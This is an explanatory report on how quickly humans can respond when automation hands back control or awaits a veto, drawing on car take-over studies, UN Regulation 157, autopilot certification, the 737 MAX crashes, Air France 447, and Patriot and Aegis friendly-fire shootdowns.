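The six-second average buffer partly reflects which warnings researchers chose to test, so it isn't a measured optimum. Eight of the ten studies recommended the longest warning they had tested, or something longer. If researchers rarely try more than 7 or 8 seconds, their recommendations can't show that 12 would be worse. A smaller problem is that one study recommended a 15-second warning, which raises the average from 5.3 seconds to six.

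The buffer is also longer than the time margin because it includes the time needed for the manoeuvre. One experiment in the review gave young drivers a seven-second warning at 120 km/h in dense traffic. They took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds, which left an average buffer of about 3.5 seconds. If their times followed the lognormal curve and the hazard were a stationary obstacle, about 12 per cent of such drivers would start too late to stop by braking alone, though some of them could still steer around it.

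Because drivers and situations differ so much, Liang and colleagues favour a warning time that adapts. The car would predict how long a particular driver needs on a particular road, perhaps using traffic density and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze, and then add a suitable buffer. A driver holding a tablet would get an earlier request than one watching the road. However, the car has to make this prediction correctly before it sends the request, and if it underestimates, it gives too little time to a driver who needs more.

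The range of the car's sensors limits how early it can request a takeover for an unexpected hazard. At 120 km/h, a 12-second warning of a stationary obstacle requires the car to detect it from 400 metres away. A 40-second warning, matching the time steering took to settle, would require more than 1.3 kilometres. Warnings that long are realistic for things identified in advance, such as a motorway exit or roadworks on a map.

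Researchers have no agreed way to measure how well drivers recover after the first input. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, including lane position, heart rate and the driver's own rating of comfort, and some of them conflict. For example, a driver who brakes hard keeps further from the obstacle, which counts as good for distance but bad for comfort. This makes results on recovery much harder to combine than take-over times.

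### What a car must do if nobody answers

International rules for level 3 cars do not rely on the driver responding in time. The United Nations (2020) adopted Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, in June 2020, and it came into force in January 2021. The first version covered single-lane driving at up to 60 km/h, which made it mainly a rule for traffic jams, according to *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. A later version allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

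The amended text, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), calls a take-over request a transition demand. The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When it needs the driver, events must follow a set order:

1. The car gives the transition demand and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. It keeps driving, and may slow down.
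2. Within four seconds, it must escalate the warning if the driver has not taken over.
3. If there is still no response, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began.
4. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.

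The ten seconds is the minimum time the car must wait before it begins to stop. People sometimes describe it as the time a driver has to respond, but the driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. A car with a severe failure may begin stopping at once. If a collision becomes imminent in the meantime, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

Ten seconds is longer than most of the warnings in the experiments, but shorter than the time Lu's viewers needed to place the surrounding cars accurately. The shortfall matters less than it would in the BMW simulator, where a driver who did nothing would have crashed. Under the regulation, the car moves to a safe state by default if the driver hasn't taken over when the time runs out, so the main result of a slow response is that the car stops.

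For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the takeover demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The demand would therefore have to come at least 524 metres before the exit, and the driver would have up to 19 seconds to take over.

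Stopping is also risky, because a car that can't reach the hard shoulder may come to rest in a lane of fast traffic, where it becomes the same kind of obstacle that the BMW volunteers had to avoid. The hazard lights and gentle braking give the drivers behind some time to react. The manoeuvre is safer than leaving the car with nobody in control, but some risk remains, so the regulation's term "minimum risk" is accurate.

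The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is able to answer a demand, by looking for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the car hasn't confirmed at least two such signs within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond suitably within 15 more seconds, it must issue a transition demand. The car could therefore keep driving for about 45 seconds after the driver falls asleep before it issues the demand.

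The check on a driver who does respond is weaker. During a transition demand, the driver can switch the system off just by taking hold of the wheel, if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors counts as attentive. A driver could meet that test within two or three seconds, long before knowing how fast the car behind is approaching. The driver can also switch the system off by steering or braking firmly while holding the wheel. The car may then phase out its steering assistance, and it must keep emergency braking on, which gives some protection while the driver is still working out what is happening on the road.

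### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. Volunteers in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them respond more slowly than they would on a road. They also know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen within the hour, which may make them respond faster. Nobody knows whether these two effects cancel out.

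Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in take-over times between simple desktop simulators and the most realistic category, which included real cars. They think simulators show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. If so, handheld devices probably also delay take-overs on real roads, but the delay might not be 1.33 seconds.

Data from real cars give shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But the drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so this average is a poor guide to how long somebody absorbed in a film would need.

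Rare failures are even harder to measure with drivers than with nuclear crews. Many of the studies had about 20 participants, and even if none of the 20 failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A simulator session is also too short to show how drivers behave after a year in which the car has never needed help. The BMW volunteers stopped watching because researchers had told them the system was flawless. An owner might come to believe this even more firmly from experience.

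## How long pilots need to recognise that automation has failed

Airline pilots whose autopilot fails are usually better placed to respond than drivers whose car hands back control. They train for failures, two of them share the cockpit, and at least one should be watching the instruments. In cruise they are also several miles above the ground. Manufacturers may therefore count on a pilot's response when they argue that an aircraft would survive a failure, so somebody has to decide how many seconds to allow for that response.

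### The delays that certification assumes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and its *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) advises manufacturers how to show that an autopilot is safe. The document divides the pilot's delay into two parts. Recognition time runs from the failure until a pilot with no view outside could be expected to recognise the need to act. Reaction time runs from then until the pilot starts to recover the aircraft. The table gives the delays for an abrupt failure, in which the autopilot suddenly drives a control to its limit.

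| Phase of flight | Recognition (normal minimum) | Reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | 1 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Approach | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | 1 s | none | 1 s |

Pilots get less time on approach because the FAA assumes they are already watching closely.

To test a design, engineers introduce the failure at the worst combination of weight, speed and altitude. The test pilot waits for the recognition point and then for the reaction time to pass, and must then return the aircraft to normal flight without a dangerous manoeuvre. The required wait compensates for test pilots knowing that a failure is coming. On an approach, an airliner descending at 700 feet a minute loses about 23 feet during a two-second delay, even if the failure doesn't steepen the descent. Tests of this kind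 help to set the lowest height at which the autopilot may stay engaged.

Slow failures have no standard recognition time, so the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a sign that a pilot should notice, such as a certain instrument deviation. The FAA accepts that a gradual sideways drift in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant time if no alarm warns of the bank angle. The three seconds allowed for reaction begin only after recognition.

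These figures date back to at least 1965, when the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1* used three seconds for climb, cruise and descent and one second for low approaches. It justified them by the rule that at least one pilot monitors the autopilot at all times. FAA (1999) wrote that recent accidents and incidents involving pilots and autopilots had shown a need to re-examine the agency's wider policy, but the 2014 guidance kept both figures.

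American and foreign regulators who jointly reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 looked for studies supporting the figures and found none. According to BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet*, they cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and react to emergencies, even ones they expected.

### Four seconds on the 737 MAX

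The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

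Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to use a pair of cutout switches on the console between the seats.

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they train for, and respond within four seconds. Bellamy (2019) quotes the regulators' account of the arithmetic:

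0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

A pilot should have been able to overcome a movement of that size. But if the pilot did nothing for nine seconds, the stabiliser would have reached its limit of 2.5 degrees.

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds. Boeing raised that limit and extended the system to lower speeds in March 2016, a year before certification, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. At the same rate of movement, the original version would have stopped after about two seconds even if the pilot did nothing. The later version could keep moving the stabiliser for up to nine seconds, so each second of delay in that time made the situation worse.

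Boeing already had evidence that some pilots would be slow to recognise a failure. In 2012 its engineers simulated a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One test pilot, helped by a colleague, recognised it and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", a term that in certification normally means deaths and the loss of the aircraft. The engineer who reported this asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

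Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds and that taking more than ten had a catastrophic result. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of having shared the documents with the FAA. Boeing rated a false activation in the normal range of flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic.

Two pilots are too few to show how often a crew would be that slow. But if the median were four seconds and σ were 0.6, about 6 per cent of responses would take longer than ten seconds.

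### Several alarms from one faulty sensor

Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, the angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading. Before MCAS moved anything, the captain's control column began to shake around take-off, warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

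The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses preliminary flight data to reconstruct what happened. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim it back up about three seconds after the movement ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began. The captain may well have noticed sooner and pulled on the column, so the 12 seconds do not measure how long recognition took, but they are three times as long as Boeing had assumed for the whole response.

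After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. This was the correct procedure, but it did not reverse the nose-down trim that MCAS had already applied. The crew had to keep pulling to stay level, and they needed more time to correct the trim. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

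On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, when their inputs were too small. Each press of the trim switches stopped MCAS for only five seconds. Boeing had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

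Boeing's simulator tests had left out the alarms. Engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop but had no shaking column or conflicting airspeed readings to make sense of. The certification process made this omission easier to miss because it concentrated on parts that had changed since the previous 737 and parts affected by those changes. As the Joint Authorities Technical Review points out in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the angle-of-attack sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS.

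The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing and other airliner manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could set off wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alarms sound together.

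The redesign of MCAS made slow pilot responses less harmful instead of relying on pilots to react faster. The FAA treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues in its review of the modified aircraft (FAA, 2022). The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it by pulling on the column.

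### How surprise slows trained pilots

Pilots can take longer to deal with even a single clear alarm if they don't expect it. A NASA psychologist and two airline pilots tested this with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The emergencies were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, all standard training exercises. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but took longer and responded less appropriately and less consistently when they came unexpectedly.

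In another simulator experiment, airline pilots recovered from a stall both with and without warning, and followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. Psychologists explain this partly by how pilots interpret their instruments, which depends on what they think is happening. Replacing a wrong idea takes effort and can require deliberate reasoning, which suffers under stress. Until pilots find the right explanation, they may be confused or settle on another wrong one.

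These experiments probably understate the effect, since pilots in a simulator study, like the drivers, expect something to go wrong.

Training can help, but ordinary checks provide weak training because they use standard scenarios that pilots can largely predict. In a later experiment, pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable scenarios did better in an unexpected situation than pilots who had practised with predictable ones, although the groups did not differ significantly in the control tests. Pilots seem to need practice in identifying an emergency as well as in handling it.

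### Air France 447

Pilots can fail to diagnose a problem correctly even when they have minutes rather than seconds. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

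Four minutes is more than sixty times the delay that the FAA assumes in cruise. The crew could not have used all of it, because recovering from a stall uses up altitude, but they had far longer than any driver in a take-over experiment. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half into the emergency and did not identify the stall either.

The warnings made the diagnosis harder. French investigators concluded that the successive failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked probes or find the right procedure, a finding the NTSB cites in comparing the accident with the two MAX crashes. The stall warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute, then stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

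A time-reliability curve would have given this crew an excellent chance, but more time was little help while they misunderstood the situation.

### Crews that did respond in time

Accident reports are a biased sample, since a crew that deals with a failure promptly usually lands and attracts little attention. For example, on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, a different crew had the same false sensor reading, shaking column and repeated activations. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the system back on, saw the problem return, and cut it out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

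Boeing and the FAA relied on crews to recognise a failure and intervene. After the first 737 MAX crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the trained pilot was part of the system, and that the procedure for a runaway stabiliser was the same whatever the cause. The FAA's head of aviation safety later defended the agency's decision to keep the MAX flying by saying that the design philosophy assumed pilots would intervene.

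On the successful flight, the crew had time to find the cutout switches because they kept correcting the trim while they looked for a solution. They used the switches only after the system had activated several times, and the NTSB counts theirs among the three flights on which pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Reminding pilots of the procedure wasn't enough to prevent the second crash. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that listed nine possible signs of a faulty sensor but did not mention MCAS. The agency had removed the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, the engineer who divided situation awareness into three levels, told Congress that the list did not help pilots enough in diagnosing the problem, and that what they saw and felt differed significantly from an ordinary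 runaway stabiliser.

Trained pilots can respond within a few seconds to a failure they recognise. The 747 pilots did so when the emergencies happened as they had practised them, and so did one of Boeing's two test pilots. It is doubtful whether pilots would respond as quickly when the failure looks like something else.

### Designs that skip the diagnosis

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots instructions for avoiding a mid-air collision so that they don't have to work out a response themselves. It tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If one comes too close, TCAS gives a spoken command such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots train to begin the manoeuvre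 within five seconds, and faster if the command changes.

Pilots who get a command from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, don't have to find the other aircraft or work out which way to go before they act. This removes most of the time they would need to understand the situation and decide what to do, but they have to trust the command. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while an air traffic controller was telling them to descend, and they followed the controller. The crew of a cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS command to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on both.

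Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a command. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system therefore flies the recovery itself. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not acted by the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

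The system is designed to act late because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch it off if it kept interrupting them. It can act without asking the pilot because the right response to an imminent crash is nearly always to pull up. But like MCAS, it depends on accurate data, and an error in the map or in the aircraft's position could make it pull up needlessly or fail to pull up when it should.

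In 2016 a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, noticed within seconds and shouted over the radio to recover, but the student could not respond. An automated system on the F-16 pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and survived.

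## Deciding within seconds whether to veto a missile launch

Unlike the F-16's ground-collision system, an air-defence crew has no single response that is nearly always right. They should fire at once if the object on the radar is an incoming missile, but must not fire if it is a friendly aircraft. They have to identify it while it flies towards them at several hundred metres a second.

Much of the evidence comes from Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army manual, lists a radar, eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station for each battery. An officer and an assistant sit side by side in the control station, each watching a screen. A tactical director oversees several batteries from a battalion command post.

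### What happens if a Patriot crew does nothing

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Hawley (2017) describes both in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on long experience as an engineering psychologist for the Army.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | The radar finds an object and the computer decides what kind it is | Same |
| Identify | The system sends a coded query that friendly aircraft should answer, and the crew add what they know | Same |
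| Decide | The crew must authorise a launch | The system launches unless the crew halt it |
| If the crew do nothing | No launch | Launch |
| After launch | The crew can abort the missile in flight | Same |

So if the crew does nothing before time runs out, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode. Automatic mode is therefore a form of management by exception. In both modes, a veto can still help after launch, until the interceptor reaches its target. If an interceptor averaged one kilometre a second, a crew firing at something 16 miles away would have about 26 seconds to change their minds, but they could use that time only if they kept doubting the target after deciding to shoot at it.

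The crew mostly see symbols, such as one for an aircraft and another for a ballistic missile. They can press a tab to see more data, including the object's speed, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had travelled with a Patriot battery.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system that the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and letting a warhead through could have killed millions. Patriot watches lower and busier airspace, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks their apparent success then made the Army complacent about using the mode among friendly aircraft.

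### The RAF Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into what followed:

1. The Tornado began its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them.
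2. Their system sent a coded query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, and no cockpit warning told the airmen.
3. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet at 2.48 a.m. and killed both men on board.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the threat from Iraq. The missile crew also lacked a direct link to their battalion because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

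Published figures for how long the crew has to decide differ by a factor of six or more. The Ministry of Defence puts the time to decide whether to engage at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the "engagement decision" time at less than ten seconds. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators in the war had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution.

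None of them defines when the interval starts or ends. Judging by the wording, the minute probably covers most of the approach, from the appearance of the threat to the last moment for a decision. The ten seconds may be only the final part, when the crew could stop a launch the computer had already recommended, so both figures could be right.

The battery's mode is also unclear. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. If the launch was automatic, the time available to veto it matters most, whereas if the crew authorised it, they could have used more of the minute before acting.

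One minute looks like a low estimate of the Tornado's flying time to the battery. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) places the aircraft about 16 miles from the battery when it was hit, and describes that distance as one minute's flying time. Covering 16 miles in a minute requires 960 mph, well above the speed of sound. At 600 mph, the Tornado would have needed 96 seconds. But the battery's crew thought they were facing a missile, so they had to plan for a faster target.

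More time would probably have saved this aircraft. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, without the crew having to work out the mistake. But they could not have known that a delay was safe, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The Navy F/A-18

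After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before anything fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The precaution failed ten days later, on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the shootdown from a US Central Command summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. The reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and two interceptors were soon in the air. The interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant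 Nathan White.

According to The Washington Post, the command post ordered the launch, but in Hawley's account the tactical director meant only to prepare. The director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The order had changed the default from holding fire to firing, which cut off the second look the director was trying to begin.

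Nobody can time these steps exactly because, according to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working. His unnamed Army sources told him that the interceptors launched before anyone could check whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

Another battery, about 100 miles further back, had time to make that check. Its screen had also changed the second F/A-18 to an enemy missile, and the crew had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held their fire. This is a single case from anonymous sources, and the crew may have felt less threatened than the one at the front. Still, it suggests that a little more time would have helped, because pressing one button brought up the information that exposed the mistake.

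The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had fired. The battery had lost contact with the command post and was free to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If so, the officers' distrust protected those aircraft even though they had no extra time to decide, but holding back would have been dangerous if the missiles had been real.

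Agreement between the batteries may have been weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that two Patriot radars following the same aircraft could create a "ghost" target. A pulse from one radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the other slightly late, so the second radar shows an object further away than the aircraft. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds adds 15 kilometres to the apparent range, because light travels 30 kilometres in that time and radars halve the distance to allow for the return trip. At some heights and distances, the ghost appears to fall like a ballistic missile.

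Postol calls his explanation a guess in his title, but Hawley also attributes the false track to interference between radars. In Hawley's account, there was no missile, and the interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

The two accounts lead to different views of whether a veto was still possible after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors, because it judged the available evidence sufficient. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

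### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the main combat phase of the 2003 war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two against friendly aircraft, which the military calls fratricides, were 18 per cent of the total. Because there were so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from 2 to 52 per cent.

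The rate is much lower as a share of all flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, so two losses come to about 0.005 per cent. The 18 per cent figure is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to fire, because it measures how often an engagement was a mistake.

Even an accurate classifier needs checking when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. There were about 4,500 friendly sorties for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. If the computer classified 99.98 per cent of those sorties correctly and mistook only one in 4,500 for a missile, crews would see about as many false missiles as real ones.

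### Trust without expertise

Patriot's crews had not learned to expect such mistakes. After the head of the air-defence branch worried about "absolute trust in automation", Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the shootdowns. Tests over the years had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could, and the operators' training left out the test findings.

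Hawley calls this undisciplined automation, and it matches Bainbridge's account of operators left with the tasks designers could not automate. Patriot training relied on rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. In his view, an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, because the crew can veto a launch but do not know enough to recognize when they should.

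Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had reason to see the accidents as confirmation. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about trust and recommended more operator control. It put more weight on equipment than Hawley did, listing the coded identification system's poor performance first among the shortfalls and also finding weak links between Patriot and other air-defence systems. Better training could not have repaired the Tornado's transponder, but it might have made the Patriot crew less certain about what the lack of a reply meant.

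The Army later gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe. In this setting, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, and the launchers need not be on standby, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests, particularly when crews met situations they had not trained for.

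### Minutes were not enough on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the captain fired two missiles.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is more than twenty times the shorter estimate for the Tornado. The captain had told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles, but he let the aircraft come closer while the ship repeated its radio warnings. During that extra time, his crew kept giving him wrong information.

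They told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, but the ship's own recordings showed that it was climbing steadily. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the altitude was changing. Operators had to work this out by comparing readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, in the middle of a battle.

Another minute might have helped if somebody had used it to compare two altitude readings, but it would have done little for a crew who already believed they were facing an Iranian F-14 and interpreted new reports to fit that belief. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat. He was not in a gun battle, which may have made it easier for him to consider other explanations.

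The shootdown led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) in about 1990. Researchers interviewed naval officers about real encounters and found that they rarely compared several responses. The officers put most of their effort into working out what an approaching aircraft was, and the response usually followed from that.

The programme therefore concentrated on the understanding stage. Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues built an experimental display that showed a contact's past height and speed, and the evidence for and against each explanation of what it was doing. In simulated encounters, experienced officers using the display needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Other TADMUS researchers trained crews to pass on important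 information before anyone asked for it.

A display of the aircraft's past altitudes would have addressed the exact error made on the Vincennes. The results are less conclusive about wrongful shootings, because taking more defensive actions doesn't necessarily mean sparing more airliners. They do show that designers can reduce the time people need to understand a situation without making them react faster.

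### When waiting costs lives

Requiring a crew's consent for every launch can also kill people. According to the Arms Control Association, batteries had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage an Iraqi FROG-7, a short-range rocket. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report in *The Human Side of Automation* that crews in both Gulf wars engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode under an operator's supervision. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements in 2003 successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

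The hypothetical supervisor responds within ten seconds 65 per cent of the time. Under a consent rule that gave her ten seconds to approve each launch, she would have been too late for about three of the nine missiles. Under automatic fire, she would instead be too late to save a friendly aircraft about a third of the time, even if she always recognised the error.

Those mistakes can kill very different numbers of people. The two shootdowns of 2003 killed three airmen. In February 1991 a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia after a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from engaging it. A rule that prevented both shootdowns but let one such missile through would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

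Hawley accepts that the argument holds for mass attacks, in which so many missiles arrive together that people could not keep up if they had to approve every shot. The argument is weaker for conditions like those of 2003, when a few missiles arrived among thousands of friendly flights. It also doesn't cover the Tornado, which the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times.

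After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks there was often too little time for this to work against ballistic missiles. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

Some precautions avoid the trade-off by reducing the number of friendly aircraft a crew has to judge. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. Computers can also rule out some targets without delaying the others. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that batteries did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they would land.

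### The Red Sea and Kuwait

The Navy's cruisers use a combat system called Aegis, which can also engage targets with different amounts of human control. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares Aegis with Patriot and argues that doctrine and training can lead organisations to use similar technology very differently. It adds that accidents remain possible even when an organisation works to reduce overreliance on machines.

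On 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed within one or two aircraft lengths of another jet. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that a Navy investigation attributed the mistake to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

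Both launches came between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. At 11.25 the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Seck, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, which was far too late for the two jets under fire. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

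The better opportunity to intervene came before the launch. The data link that shared aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening, and the identification system had been faulty for weeks. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody had labelled the two jets "unknown". An extra minute at the console would have helped only if someone had used it to call the carrier. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions from the public version, so it is hard to judge how much time the cruiser's captain thought he had.

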